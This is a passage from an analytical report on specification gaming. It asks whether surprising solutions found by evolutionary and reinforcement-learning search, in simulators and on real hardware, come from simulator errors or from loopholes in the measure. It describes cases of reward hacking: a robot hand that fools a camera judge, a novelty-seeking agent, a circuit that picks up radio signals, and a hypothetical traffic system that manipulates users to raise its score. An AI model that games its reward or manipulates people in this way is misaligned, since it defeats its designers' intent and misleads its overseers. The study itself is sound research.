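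A reward for novelty can have loopholes too. A developer named Whidden trained an agent to play Pokémon Red and rewarded it whenever the screen looked different enough from those it had already recorded. The agent soon got outdoors, then stayed near animated water and flowers in the first town, where the moving pixels kept producing screens that counted as new. After Whidden raised the novelty threshold, the agent began to explore the rest of the map.

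### Carbon atoms, lenses and rocks

A simulator error and a measure loophole are hard to separate when the same formula describes the world and scores the candidates. William Punch worked with physicists looking for new low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, similar to the buckyball, a hollow cage of 60 atoms. The search scored candidates using the physicists' model of the forces between atoms, and it gave excellent scores to an arrangement with all the atoms at the same point in space.

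Lehman and colleagues don't give the formula, but a standard one in chemistry, the Buckingham potential, shows how this can happen. It gives the energy of two atoms a distance r apart as

E(r) = A e^(−Br) − C/r⁶,

where A, B and C are positive constants that depend on the material. The first term represents repulsion and the second attraction. The formula works well at the distances normally found between atoms. As r approaches zero, however, the repulsion levels off at A while the attraction grows without limit, so the energy falls towards minus infinity. Sixty atoms form 1,770 pairs, and stacking them all on one point exploits this error in every pair at once.

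Real carbon atoms can't share a point, so the stacked atoms fail the transfer test. By that standard the carbon case is a simulator error, although Lehman and colleagues class it as a misspecified measure. They describe the physicists' model as well vetted, which presumably means it had worked for arrangements people had thought to try. After the physicists patched the model, the search found another arrangement that broke a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

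Christian Gagné and colleagues used evolution to design a system of lenses. An earlier paper had used another method to find two families of designs that were probably optimal. The evolved design beat them by a factor of two and met the formal specification, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick.

A lens 20 metres thick is consistent with the laws of optics. The specification set no realistic limit on thickness, so this is mainly a measure loophole, but it could also involve a simulator error. If the glass transmits 99.9% of the light through each centimetre, 20 metres of it transmits only 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 14%. A calculation that ignored absorption would greatly overestimate the light passing through this lens, although the error would be negligible for an ordinary one.

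Marc Schoenauer tried to work out the structure of underground rock from the echoes of controlled explosions. He scored possible layouts with geologists' standard measure of how well the waves aligned. The highest-scoring layouts were chaotic piles of many-sided rocks, which an expert rejected as absurd. The echo calculation may have been accurate, since quite different layouts can produce similar echoes. The measure didn't include the expert's knowledge of which layouts are plausible, so this looks like a measure loophole.

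Dharna and colleagues sort such cases by whether the repair is usually a change to the reward or to the environment. They call the boundary fuzzy because the reward and the environment together define the task. The carbon case falls on that boundary because patching the physicists' model changed both.

### The specification-gaming list

Krakovna and colleagues collected around 60 examples by April 2020 from existing lists and contributors. A later copy of the list, *Specification Gaming Examples*, has 62 entries, dating from the early 1980s to 2021. Anyone can submit an example through an online form, so the current version may be longer.

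The classification in the table below is new, because the list doesn't record causes. It is based on the list's short descriptions, and another reader might well classify several entries differently.

| Cause | Entries | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Loophole in a hand-written measure, rule or test | 31 | An arm flips a Lego block over instead of stacking it |
| Faulty simulated physics or sensors | 12 | Creatures clip one leg into another and slide along the ground |
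| Fault in other software | 8 | A hockey-playing program makes an opponent disappear |
| Human or learned judge makes a mistake | 6 | A robot hand hovers between the camera and an object and seems to hold it |
| Unforeseen use of hardware | 3 | An evolved circuit picks up radio signals from nearby computers |
| Error in a learned simulator | 2 | The Doom agent puts out fireballs |

Faulty simulated worlds, whether hand-written or learned, account for 14 of the 62 entries, or 23%. Loopholes in hand-written measures, rules and tests account for 31, or half. Mistaken judges are also faults in the measure, and including them raises that share to 60%.

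A stricter count would drop NERO and *Sonic the Hedgehog*, where an agent slipped through the walls of a level, because neither game represents a real system. That leaves 12 entries, or 19%. A more generous count would add five doubtful ones:

- an arm that moved a block to its target by moving the table
- a walking robot that wedged a ball into its leg joint so that it couldn't drop it
- an agent that nudged a virtual pinball table to keep scoring
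- simulated creatures that gained energy by suffocating themselves
- a simulated species that lived largely by eating its own young, because giving birth cost no energy

This brings the total to 19, or 31%. Including software faults of every kind adds the 8 in the table and a text generator that produced obscenities because a coding mistake had reversed its reward. The total is then 28 entries, or 45%. It passes half only if faulty judges also count as software bugs.

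Seventeen entries on the list repeat cases from Lehman and colleagues. Of the other 45, 8 (18%) involve faulty simulated worlds, so the result doesn't depend on counting the same cases twice. Simulator errors are a substantial minority in both collections, but neither supports calling them the main cause.

### Curated stories and actual rates

These shares reflect which stories people chose to tell and which ones editors kept. About six exploits in the evolution collection involve faulty physics, including the carbon case. Suppose each anecdote was one submission, so that the editors left out 58 of the 90. The share of all submissions involving faulty physics could then range from about 7%, if none of the omitted ones did, to 71%, if all of them did.

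The specification-gaming list has a different bias. It leaves out most valid unexpected solutions by design, so it can't show how common they are compared with exploits.

Many surprises never reach any collection. Researchers usually fix the problem, rerun the experiment and publish the version that worked. Lehman and colleagues give three reasons: many researchers consider surprise too subjective for a scientific paper, the strange result often has little to do with the research question, and reviewers often penalise papers that break the convention of reporting only the final, successful experiments.

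Researchers probably fix many simulator bugs without reporting them, but they also correct flawed measures without reporting them, and it's hard to say which kind of case goes unrecorded more often. Physics bugs may be overrepresented in the surviving stories because a creature that shoots across the floor makes a memorable video. Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying researchers about how often they experience surprise, which would at least avoid relying on the best anecdotes.

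*Causal Reward World Models* (2026) reports rates for measure loopholes in reward functions that two automated methods, Eureka and URDP, generated for 20 tasks in which robots handle objects. It found specification gaming, where agents earned high rewards while failing the task, in 10.4% of Eureka's reward functions and 4.7% of URDP's. The paper was promoting a rival method, so its authors had some incentive to find faults in these two. Comparing the causes properly would also require counting how many agents in the same runs exploited the simulated physics.

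### The failure-of-abstraction reply

An argument from Krakovna and colleagues would make much of this sorting unnecessary. They discuss a simulated robot that was supposed to walk but hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. In their view, the underlying problem was "a failure of abstraction" rather than the bug, because the task rested on incorrect assumptions about the simulator's physics. Designers also make such assumptions about real systems, often without noticing.

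Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a hypothetical traffic management system. Its designers might assume that the routing infrastructure has no software bugs or security holes, and a capable enough agent could discover that it does. The researchers expect such mistaken assumptions to become more likely as tasks grow too complex for anyone to consider every detail.

The reply weakens the deflationary argument, because a designer can be wrong about a real system as well as a simulated one. The specification-gaming list includes a few physical examples. One owner connected his Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, to a neural network that he rewarded for speed and penalised for hitting the bumper sensors. The robot learned to drive backwards, because it had no bumpers on the back. A Lego robot rewarded for staying on a track reversed along a straight section by turning alternately left and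 right, instead of following the curve ahead.

But the reply is general because it widens the meaning of "bug". Krakovna and colleagues include the training environment in the task specification, so a fault in the physics counts as a misspecified task by definition. Sims also made a false assumption when he expected fast creatures to walk. Almost every surprise involves some false assumption, so a description this broad can't show how much improving the physics would help.

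The reply also doesn't show that exploitable assumptions are as common outside simulators. Some can no longer be exploited once the search moves to a real machine. For example, a designer may assume that a body can't gain energy from nothing, which is sometimes false in a physics engine but always true of a real machine.

Krakovna and colleagues say the assumption that an agent can't alter its own performance measure holds in a sealed simulator. In the real world, they say, the measure is in a computer or in people's heads, where an agent might reach it. For example, their traffic system could raise its score by nudging users towards destinations that are easier to reach. This is a good reason to expect some new kinds of surprise outside simulators, though the post offers only hypothetical examples.

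The reply also does not settle how easily a search can find a false assumption. Suppose one candidate in a million triggers some fault. A simulated search of a million independent candidates has a 63% chance of triggering it, whereas a physical robot that makes 1,000 attempts has a 0.1% chance. The fault would have to be about 1,000 times as common for the robot to have the same chance as the simulated search. Failed attempts can also damage a real robot, which gives its designers a reason to restrict what it tries.

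The traffic system wouldn't have the robot's protection. If it routed a million cars a day and could try something different with each one, it would make as many attempts in a day as the simulated search, without a simulator.

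## Surprising behaviour that survives a better simulator

Tallying old anecdotes by cause doesn't show what the same searches would have found in a better simulator. Robotics offers a more direct test. A controller that relies on simulator errors will do worse on a real machine, a loss of performance called the reality gap. Since the 1990s, researchers have narrowed this gap by stopping search from exploiting the errors. If the deflationary reading is right, surprises should become rare once researchers use these methods.

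### Randomizing what a controller shouldn't rely on

An evolutionary run typically involves hundreds of thousands of tests, as Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis*, points out. That is too many for most real robots, and modelling a robot accurately in every detail is slow and difficult. Jakobi's alternative, the minimal simulation, models only what the behaviour needs:

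1. The designers choose the few features that the behaviour should depend on, such as how far the robot moves when its wheels turn.
2. They model those features roughly and vary them a little from trial to trial, so that a controller can't depend on exact values.
3. The program has to contain other details too, such as the brightness of the background. The designers vary these so widely that a controller relying on any of them will often fail.
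4. They keep the controllers that succeed reliably over many trials.

The last step matters because an exploit can win on average even if it often fails. Suppose a controller that doesn't rely on any false detail of the simulator always scores 10, while an exploit scores 30 when a certain false detail is present and 2 when it is absent. If each trial has a 50% chance of including the detail, the exploit averages 16 and wins. If the designers score each controller by its worst result in ten trials, the exploit wins only when the detail is present in all ten, which happens about once in a thousand times.

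One of Jakobi's experiments used a robot at Sussex University that moved a camera on an overhead frame. The controllers had to distinguish a triangle from a square and steer towards the triangle under very noisy conditions. Jakobi reports that those that were reliably fit in simulation were also extremely robust on the real machine. He also evolved a controller for a walking robot with sixteen motors, which had to wander, avoid objects and back away from anything it bumped into. He reports that this controller transferred perfectly to the real robot.

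A minimal simulation can be completely wrong about the details it randomizes, because controllers learn to ignore them. It is still vulnerable to errors in the features its designers chose to model, and to anything they didn't think of as a feature, such as the length of the time step.

Muratore and colleagues used domain randomization on their balancing machines. This method starts from a full simulator and varies its uncertain quantities, such as masses, friction and delays. The variation discourages strategies that need one exact friction value or perfect timing.

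Adding more versions of a simulator does not remove an error that they all share. OpenAI's hide-and-seek arena varied its walls and the number of boxes from game to game, but agents could always push themselves in mid-air, so box surfing worked in every game. The designers could have blocked surfing by allowing mid-air pushing in only some games, but they would first have had to realise that it mattered.

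Because domain randomization usually rewards the average score across versions of the simulator, it may keep an exploit that scores very well in a minority of them. With the scores above, the exploit beats the honest controller on average whenever the false detail is present in more than 29% of trials.

Both methods can also remove valid unexpected solutions. A fast, delicate movement that works only at the real floor's friction will score badly across a wide range of floors, even though it would succeed on the robot. A drop in surprising strategies after randomization therefore would not prove that the missing ones were exploits.

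### Using the robot to find the errors

Randomization requires designers to guess where the simulator might be wrong. Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013), in *Crossing the Reality Gap*, describe the transferability approach, which instead uses a small number of tests on the robot. The search still runs in simulation, but the researchers occasionally run a candidate on the robot and measure how far its behaviour differs from the simulated version. A statistical model then estimates this difference for candidates that haven't been run on the robot, based on a description of what each one does. The search favours candidates that score well and seem likely to transfer.

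*Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire* (2013) used the approach to evolve a collection of walking gaits in one run. The method can detect any error that makes a tested behaviour differ on the robot, including a faulty collision routine, without anyone having to diagnose the cause. But it can miss errors that affect only behaviours unlike those tested, and it may reject a good gait because the simulator models it badly. It also doesn't prevent behaviours that exploit loopholes in the measure, such as toppling, which would work on a real floor too.

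In *Robots that can adapt like animals*, Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) used real tests to correct the simulator's predictions after the search had finished. They wanted a six-legged robot to find a new way of walking within minutes of being damaged. Before any damage, a search method called MAP-Elites built a map of gaits in simulation. It described each gait by the fraction of time each foot spent on the ground, with five possible values per foot, so the map had 5⁶ = 15,625 cells. MAP-Elites kept the fastest gait it found for each cell.

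Each map took 40 million simulated trials and two weeks on a 16-core computer, and contained about 13,000 gaits. When the robot is damaged, it tries a promising gait from the map, measures its speed, and revises its predictions for similar gaits. After one test of gait y, the revised prediction for another gait x is approximately

predicted speed of x = simulated speed of x + k × (measured speed of y − simulated speed of y),

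where k is close to 1 for very similar gaits and close to 0 for very different ones.

Suppose the map predicts 0.40 metres per second for a gait that reaches only 0.10 on the robot. A similar gait, in which one foot's share of time on the ground is 25 percentage points higher, has a k of about 0.75, so a prediction of 0.38 for it falls to about 0.15. If that foot's share differs by 100 percentage points, k is only about 0.06, so a prediction of 0.30 falls to 0.28, and the robot tries this very different gait next.

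The formula treats a broken leg and a mistake in the simulator the same way, since both appear as a difference between predicted and measured speed. But it can only select from what is in the map. The team also tested a real robotic arm that had to drop a ball into a bin, with 14 kinds of damage and 15 runs of each. For 12 of the 14, the arm got within 5 centimetres of the bin's centre in every run. For the other two, it did so in 60% and 80% of runs, which brought the total to 201 of 210. The arm had the most trouble when the postures it needed were outside the map.

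### A robot that walked on its elbows

One cell of the hexapod's map was for gaits in which no foot touched the ground. The team assumed this cell would stay empty, but Lehman and colleagues report that MAP-Elites filled it. In the video, the robot had flipped onto its back and was walking on its elbows with its feet in the air. The program ignored the first few tenths of a second of each trial, so any foot contact before the flip did not count.

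People often cite this gait as a case of creativity that doesn't depend on a bug. They may well be right, because elbows can push against a floor as feet do. But a simulator error could also easily show up in an empty cell, since the first candidate to reach the cell fills it, however slowly that candidate moves. Only a run on the real robot could show whether the gait depends on such an error. Lehman and colleagues label the robot in their picture of the gait as simulated, and Cully and colleagues report no hardware test of the gait.

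The real robot was also badly equipped for such a test because it estimated its speed with a depth camera on top of its body, which would face the floor if the robot turned over. When damage made the robot flip, the tracking software sometimes recorded it as having travelled several metres forwards or backwards, so the researchers counted any distance below zero or above 2 metres as zero.

The two-metre limit was sensible because the fastest gaits in a separate simulated comparison reached about 0.40 metres per second, or 2 metres in a five-second trial. Without the limit, a robot that fell on its back could have scored better than any robot that walked. That would have been a measure loophole on a physical machine, caused by a faulty measurement.

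### Arms that worked around their injuries

The same question about hardware applies to the two robot arms that worked around disabled parts. Ecarlat and colleagues disabled their arm's gripper and used MAP-Elites to find ways to move a small box to as many places on a table as possible. They expected the arm to manage only clumsy pushes.

Once the arm had forced the fingers open against the box, they gripped the box firmly enough for the arm to carry it to many positions. Lehman and colleagues don't say whether a real arm did this. The result would depend on how the researchers disabled the gripper. Fingers held shut by a weak motor or a stiff spring could open under a blow and then clamp the box, but fingers locked by a solid gear would stay shut or break.

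The other arm, which swung itself round by whipping its elbow, existed only in a simulator. Moriarty and Miikkulainen noticed that evolution was taking five times as long as before, and found that the main motor, which turned the arm at its base, was not working. The arm had to whip its elbow repeatedly until it had turned far enough.

Whether this passes the transfer test depends on friction in the dead joint. Without friction, moving the elbow one way and back would return the arm to its starting direction, however fast either movement was. Friction lets the base stay still during a slow movement and slip during a sudden one, so the arm can end up facing a new direction. Real joints have friction, so a real arm could probably use the same trick, though the size of each turn would depend on details that a simulator might get wrong.

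In both cases the researchers had disabled a part, deliberately or by accident, and were surprised that the arm could manage without it. A more accurate simulator might change the arm's movements, but it wouldn't correct the researchers' belief that the part was essential.

The same is true of a case involving groups of small robots. Mitri and colleagues evolved two-wheeled robots that were rewarded for finding food and avoiding poison, both represented by red lights that looked different only from close up. Each robot also had a blue light. The researchers expected competing robots to keep their blue lights off near food to avoid attracting rivals. Some robots switched the light on anyway but drove behind the food, where others couldn't see the light.

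Hiding behind an object only requires the object to block light, which even a crude simulator can represent correctly. Lehman and colleagues say the research used both real and simulated robots, but do not specify which kind hid.

### What researchers have confirmed on hardware

The evidence for the hexapod's other gaits is much stronger. Cully and colleagues ran 240 trials of the recovery method on the real robot, 40 in each of six conditions, and compared the results with those of a standard hand-designed gait. The table gives typical speeds in metres per second.

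| Condition of the robot | Hand-designed gait | Gait chosen with the map |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 |

With the four kinds of damage, the robot typically needed 8 attempts and about a minute to find a new gait. Only 2 of the 240 runs reached the limit of 20 attempts without meeting the team's standard for stopping. Even the undamaged robot typically needed 3 attempts, so the first gait chosen from the simulations often wasn't good enough. The undamaged robot's speed of 0.32 metres per second, a fifth below the 0.40 of the best simulated gaits, also suggests a gap between the simulator and reality.

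The researchers built the system to find new ways of walking, so the fact that no engineer planned the leg movements in these gaits doesn't make them surprising. Almost everything that search produces is unplanned, so examples of unplanned behaviour on real robots are weak evidence against the deflationary reading unless somebody expected the robots to behave differently.

A well-known example is the five-fingered robot hand that OpenAI trained in 2018 to turn a block to requested positions in its palm. The policy was trained in simulation, with randomised friction and other physical properties. On the real hand, it typically completed 13 turns in a row before failing, compared with the maximum of 50 in simulation. A policy trained without randomisation typically completed none. Without any human demonstrations, the policy learned to hold the block with some fingers while repositioning others,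 and to let gravity help turn it. These movements were unplanned, but they are easy to recognise as sensible because people make them too.

DeepMind trained controllers for small humanoid robots to play one-against-one football in simulation, then ran them on real robots without further training. The robots got up quickly after falls, anticipated the ball's movement and blocked shots. The designers hadn't scripted these tactics, but anyone who has watched football would expect them from a good player.

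Success rates on real robots have continued to improve. In 2026, for example, Jiang and colleagues raised them on two real robot arms by training inside a video model. A higher success rate shows that more of what a policy learned works in reality, but not whether any of the movements surprised the people who trained it.

The clearest confirmed surprise comes from furniture design rather than robotics. In the 1990s, Peter Bentley wanted to evolve furniture, and professional designers told him that a computer couldn't invent even a table. His program rewarded designs for having a flat top, standing upright under a load and being light enough to carry. It produced several working designs, including one with the usual four legs, one with a small heavy base, and one with a flat base and a weight inside. Someone built one of the tables, and it was still in use nearly two decades later. However,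 a table is much easier to simulate than a walking robot, and the result contradicted outside experts, while Bentley himself presumably hoped it would work.

Sorting the cases by surprise and by hardware confirmation shows how little they overlap.

| Case | Surprising or only unplanned | Confirmed on hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Elbow walking | Surprising | No reported test |
| Forcing a disabled gripper open | Surprising | Unclear |
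| Swinging an arm with a dead motor | Surprising | No, simulator only |
| Hiding behind food | Surprising | Unclear |
| Evolved table | Surprising to professional designers | Yes |
| Gaits for a damaged hexapod | Unplanned | Yes, in 240 runs |
| Finger movements of OpenAI's hand | Unplanned | Yes |
| Tactics of DeepMind's football robots | Unplanned | Yes |

The surprises seem to fade as behaviour moves onto real machines, which could support the deflationary reading but could also reflect what researchers choose to run on a robot. Cully and colleagues estimated that even comparing their method with its rivals on the real hexapod would have taken months and repeatedly worn out or broken the robot. Researchers with so little robot time use it for the behaviour they set out to produce, and may never test a curiosity such as elbow walking.

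None of the four unconfirmed surprises obviously needs unrealistic physics. They depend on elbows that grip the floor, fingers that yield, a joint with friction and an object that blocks light, all of which exist in the real world. A more accurate simulator would probably still allow them, at least in some form, but this judgement is based on the mechanisms rather than on a test with a machine.

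## Search carried out in the physical world

If simulator bugs explain the surprising strategies found in open-ended search, a search that tests every candidate on a real device should produce few surprises. The best evidence comes from electronics, where a test takes seconds and a bad design does no damage.

### A chip that told two tones apart

Thompson (1997), in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, evolved circuits directly on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA). An FPGA is a chip of many small cells. A computer loads a string of bits onto the chip to set what each cell does and how it connects to its neighbours. Thompson used a corner of 10 by 10 cells, which took 1,800 bits to configure.

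The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by putting out a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. An engineer would normally use a clock or timing components, but Thompson provided neither. Each cell reacts within a few nanoseconds, while the slower tone takes a millisecond to complete one cycle. Thompson reports that many people thought the task was impossible.

The program kept a population of 50 bit strings. It loaded each one onto the chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and measured the total output voltage during each burst. If S₁ is the sum of the five readings for the 1 kHz tone and S₁₀ the sum for the 10 kHz tone, the score was

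fitness = |k₁S₁ − k₁₀S₁₀| / 10.

The constants k₁ and k₁₀ differ by less than 1%. With equal constants, a circuit that copied its input to its output earned a small score because of a quirk in how the equipment measured the tones, and evolution got stuck on such circuits. Thompson closed this loophole in the measure, which he had found on real hardware, by setting the constants so that copying scored zero.

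The best circuit in the first generation put out a constant 5 volts. By generation 220 the best circuit mostly copied its input, and by generation 2,550 its output had waveforms that Thompson says would look absurd to a digital designer. The output looked right on an oscilloscope by generation 3,500, the last stray spikes disappeared around generation 4,100, and Thompson stopped at generation 5,000. At five seconds per test, 250,000 tests take about 14 days, which agrees with his figure of two to three weeks.

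Thompson used a program to find out which cells mattered. It held the output of one randomly chosen cell at a time constant and kept every change that did no harm. Only 32 of the 100 cells were necessary, and some of these had no path of wires to the output. Holding one of those unconnected cells constant made the circuit perform much worse, although none of its neighbours used its signal. Thompson suspected that these cells affected the others through the shared power supply or through electromagnetic coupling. Later attempts to reproduce the circuit in simulation or build it from separate chips failed.

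Lehman and colleagues call the working circuit a hoped-for result and say the surprise was how it worked. Thompson had dropped the usual design rules so that evolution could use physical effects that engineers suppress. He therefore expected something unconventional, but probably not that the circuit would need a cell that had no connected path to its output.

The finished circuit worked perfectly over the whole range of temperatures at which it had evolved, about 31°C, give or take 5 degrees, measured at the chip's case. Retellings often say, wrongly, that it worked only at the laboratory's temperature. Thompson also heated the chip to 43°C with a light bulb and cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the windows on a cold evening. At each extreme, the output for one of the tones was wrong for brief moments, which made up a small fraction of the time. The circuit had no time reference except the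 speed of its own components, which changes with temperature.

### The oscillator that was a radio

The second famous case comes from a board that Paul Layzell built for evolving circuits out of separate components. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes how he used it to look for a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit that produces a regularly repeating signal. The circuits had ten transistors connected through a grid of programmable switches, but no capacitors, which normally set the timing.

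Oscillation almost never arises by chance in such a network, so Layzell also rewarded circuits for amplifying anything at all, even noise. Let a be the strength of the output and f its average frequency over 20 samples taken within 2 milliseconds, with f_min and f_max the lowest and highest values. For frequencies above 60 Hz,

fitness = a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (25,000 − |25,000 − f|),

where k is a constant. Below 60 Hz, only a counted. Layzell chose that limit to exclude the 50 Hz hum of the British mains supply, so he had foreseen one outside signal that a circuit might amplify.

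Of 20 runs, 10 produced real oscillators within 1% of the target. Some other circuits scored well but produced only a weak, unsteady signal by amplifying radio waves from computers elsewhere in the laboratory. The tracks on the printed circuit board acted as an aerial, and an open switch provided the very sensitive input that a radio needs.

The formula shows why this scored well. A steady 20 kHz signal from the air would receive 80% of the frequency reward, while an oscillation the circuit generated itself that averaged 25 kHz but swung between 17 and 34 kHz would receive only half. The radio signals were steady enough during the 2 milliseconds of sampling, and the measure covered only that period and didn't depend on the signal's source. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) lists the radio as an example of reward hacking, alongside the boat that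 circled for points. This report classes it as a measure loophole.

The successful oscillators had hidden dependencies too. Some ran until a colleague unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench, then stopped, even though the laboratory had good power supplies and filters. The computer could make them work again by reloading them, whether the iron was on or off, but only if it set the switches in the original order. In earlier experiments, some circuits had worked only while the oscilloscope that Layzell used to observe them was connected, because it gave current a path to ground.

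Bird and Layzell argue that a simulated search couldn't practically have produced the radio, because programmers include only the interactions they think are relevant, and nobody simulating ten transistors would include the computer on the next desk. When Layzell simulated the oscillators with all the stray capacitance he expected, they didn't oscillate. For these circuits, more surprises were possible in the real world than in a simulator, which is the opposite of what we would expect if simulator bugs explained the surprises.

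It is less clear how far this extends beyond bare networks of transistors, which are unusually sensitive to their surroundings. Engineers build digital equipment to suppress the effects of its surroundings, and a program that can only send ordinary commands to a robot's motors can exploit far fewer of these effects.

### Designs that work on one device

A physical exploit works where the search found it, but it may fail on another copy of the same device. Thompson tested this by loading his final population onto a different corner of the same chip. The best circuit lost about 7% of its score, while another member of the population came within 0.1% of perfect. After 100 more generations, performance was perfect again.

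In *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021) found a much larger loss between separate chips. This kind of research had stopped for nearly two decades because Thompson's chip had gone out of production and manufacturers had begun to encrypt the format of the bit strings. The team used a modern chip whose format other people had worked out.

A simple hand-made oscillator ran at 9.4 to 9.9 MHz on four chips of the same model, a difference of about 6%. An oscillator evolved on one chip was then copied to three others. It produced no output on two of them and ran at a completely different frequency, around 30 kHz, on the third. Heating the original chip to 62°C raised the frequency by several orders of magnitude before the output stopped. The output recovered when the chip cooled.

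The evolved oscillator also had a fault on the chip on which it evolved. Its score was 1/|f − n|, where f was the target frequency and n the number of pulses counted in one second. The best circuit reached the maximum score, but its pulses came at irregular intervals, and later counts missed the target by as much as 100 Hz. Whitley and colleagues suggest several causes, including the short test. The formula also ignores the spacing of the pulses, so a circuit can reach the maximum score with unevenly spaced ones.

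| Evolved circuit | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson's tone detector | Temperature, by 8 to 12 degrees | Brief errors on one of the tones |
| Thompson's tone detector | Another corner of the same chip | Score fell by about 7% |
| Layzell's oscillators | Transistors swapped for the same type | Frequency changed by up to 30% |
| Some of Layzell's oscillators | Soldering iron unplugged | Stopped until reloaded |
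| Whitley's oscillator | Another chip of the same model | No output on two chips, wrong frequency on a third |

The optimizer's curse explains the pattern. Here, one chip's peculiarities take the place of simulator errors. They raise the winning circuit's score on that chip, but the advantage disappears on another.

Thompson proposed a remedy that resembles domain randomization. He planned to test every candidate on about ten chips from different batches, each at a different temperature, and to score it on how well it performed across all of them. The chips can run in parallel, so the search needn't slow down. Unlike a programmer who randomizes a simulator, he wouldn't have to guess how chips differ, because real chips already do. He still had to choose which conditions to vary, and a plan built around temperature and supply voltage might easily have left out the soldering iron.

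### Light-seeking robots

Robots are slower to test than circuits. The clearest surprise from evolving them on hardware comes from *Embodied Evolution* (Watson, Ficici and Pollack, 2002) and doesn't involve hidden couplings. The evolutionary search ran inside a group of eight real robots, each 12 centimetres wide, which shared a pen of 1.3 by 2 metres with a lamp in the middle. A robot that reached the lamp gained virtual energy, then drove to a random point at the edge to start again.

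The robots ran the search themselves, without a central computer. Each robot broadcast slightly mutated copies of its settings, one at a time, to neighbours within a few centimetres. Robots with more energy broadcast more often and were less likely to accept settings from others, so successful settings spread. The evolved controllers did better than one the researchers had designed by hand.

The textbook design for a light-seeking robot comes from Valentino Braitenberg, who described simple vehicles that steer towards whichever side is brighter. Some of the evolved robots reversed into the light, and others spun towards it in loops. According to Lehman and colleagues, the spinning robots kept working at high motor speeds, where the textbook design couldn't correct its course quickly enough. They also coped better with differences between individual robots and got stuck in corners less often.

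Lehman and colleagues add that spinning occupies an extremely large part of the space of possible controllers. The design that Watson and his co-authors published allows a rough check of this claim. The controller received one bit, which indicated whether the left sensor was brighter than the right. Four whole numbers from −8 to 7 set the speeds of the two wheels, so there were 16⁴ = 65,536 possible controllers. A robot could make only two movements, one for each value of the bit.

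For textbook steering, the robot must turn left when the left side is brighter and right when it isn't. Of the possible combinations, 6,580 (10%) do this. In another 45,800 (70%), the robot turns in the same direction whichever side is brighter, so it drives in loops, though in most of these it turns more sharply in one case than in the other. Many loops never reach the lamp, and many of the textbook turns are too sharp or run backwards, so the true proportions of working controllers may differ. But a random starting point is seven times as likely to lead to some form of looping as to textbook steering.

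The surprise therefore came from the researchers' expectations and the shape of the search space. Spinning towards a light needs no unusual physics, and the search would probably have found it in a reasonable simulator too. In the physical trials, spinning also had to work on eight slightly different robots that kept getting in one another's way, so those trials selected for robustness without needing an explicit criterion for it.

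Mitri and colleagues' robots are weaker evidence, because it is unclear whether those that hid behind food were real or simulated. In other runs, after some robots had come to treat blue light as a sign of food, their competitors evolved to show blue at the poison. Both strategies would work with real lights.

### Learning robots and their judges

A robot that learns by reinforcement on hardware needs a signal that it has succeeded, which often comes from a camera and a neural network trained to recognise success. In the best-known failure, a robot hand hovered between the camera and an object, so it only appeared to hold the object. Skalse and colleagues describe this as tricking the reward model.

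That hand was simulated, but the trick depends on the camera having one viewpoint, not on the physics of gripping, so a real hand could do the same in front of a real camera. A second camera would make the trick harder, because the hovering hand would have to line up with the object from two directions. A similar measurement error occurred with the damaged hexapod, a physical robot, when its tracking software wrongly recorded several metres of travel after it had fallen over.

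Long training on hardware remains unusual because it is slow and wears out the machine. In 2026, Jiang and colleagues improved the performance of two real robot arms mainly through practice inside a video model, so the judge scored mostly generated frames. A surprising strategy from such training could come from the judge, the video model or the real arm, and watching the arm alone wouldn't reveal which.

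### Chemistry and biology

In 1958, the British cyberneticist Gordon Pask placed platinum electrodes in a dish of iron salt solution and passed a limited current through it. As Bird and Layzell explain, threads of iron grew where the most current flowed and dissolved where it stopped. Pask increased the current, which allowed more growth, whenever the dish's output was closer to what he wanted.

The threads responded to vibration, temperature, magnetic fields and the chemistry of the solution, and the reward favoured whichever sensitivity was useful. In about half a day, Pask trained a dish to distinguish a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz one. He grew others that detected magnetism or acidity. These were valid solutions, because he wanted sensors. No one had specified a structure for the ear, but Pask had chosen a material in which almost any disturbance could become an input.

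In 2020, Jonathan Grizou and colleagues at the University of Glasgow published work on a search that had no target behaviour. A robot mixed oils, placed droplets of the mixture on a watery solution and filmed how they moved. A curiosity algorithm chose each new recipe to try to produce behaviour unlike what it had already recorded. With the same number of experiments, it found far more varied behaviour than choosing recipes at random did.

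Temperature, which the recipes didn't include, also affected the droplets. Small differences of the kind that occur in an ordinary room made some droplets suddenly change how they moved. The researchers then varied the temperature deliberately and mapped the different kinds of movement.

In a simulator, a reward for novelty can lead a search towards errors in the physics. In the droplet experiments, the camera recorded real events, so an odd result was either a measurement mistake or a fact about the droplets. The researchers could still mistake its cause. Droplets might move fast because the afternoon was warm rather than because of their recipe, and only repeated runs at a controlled temperature would separate the two.

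In directed evolution, biologists make many variants of a gene or molecule, keep the ones that do best in a test, mutate those and repeat. Their rule for this work is "you get what you select for", and that may not be what the experimenter had in mind.

An early example is an experiment that Sol Spiegelman's laboratory published in 1967. The team put the genetic material of a virus, a long strand of RNA, into a test tube with the enzyme that copies it and a supply of building blocks. They repeatedly moved a small sample to a fresh tube, shortening the interval between transfers as the experiment went on. Only strands that were copied quickly were likely to be in the next sample.

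Most of the RNA strand carried instructions for making new viruses, which were useless in a test tube and took time to copy. After 74 transfers, the RNA had lost 83% of its length. It copied itself much faster but could no longer produce a virus. Spiegelman's team wanted to learn what RNA would become if it only had to multiply quickly, so the direction of the change was not very surprising. For someone who wanted a fast-growing virus, the same result would have been a measure loophole in real chemistry.

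### How much physical search covers

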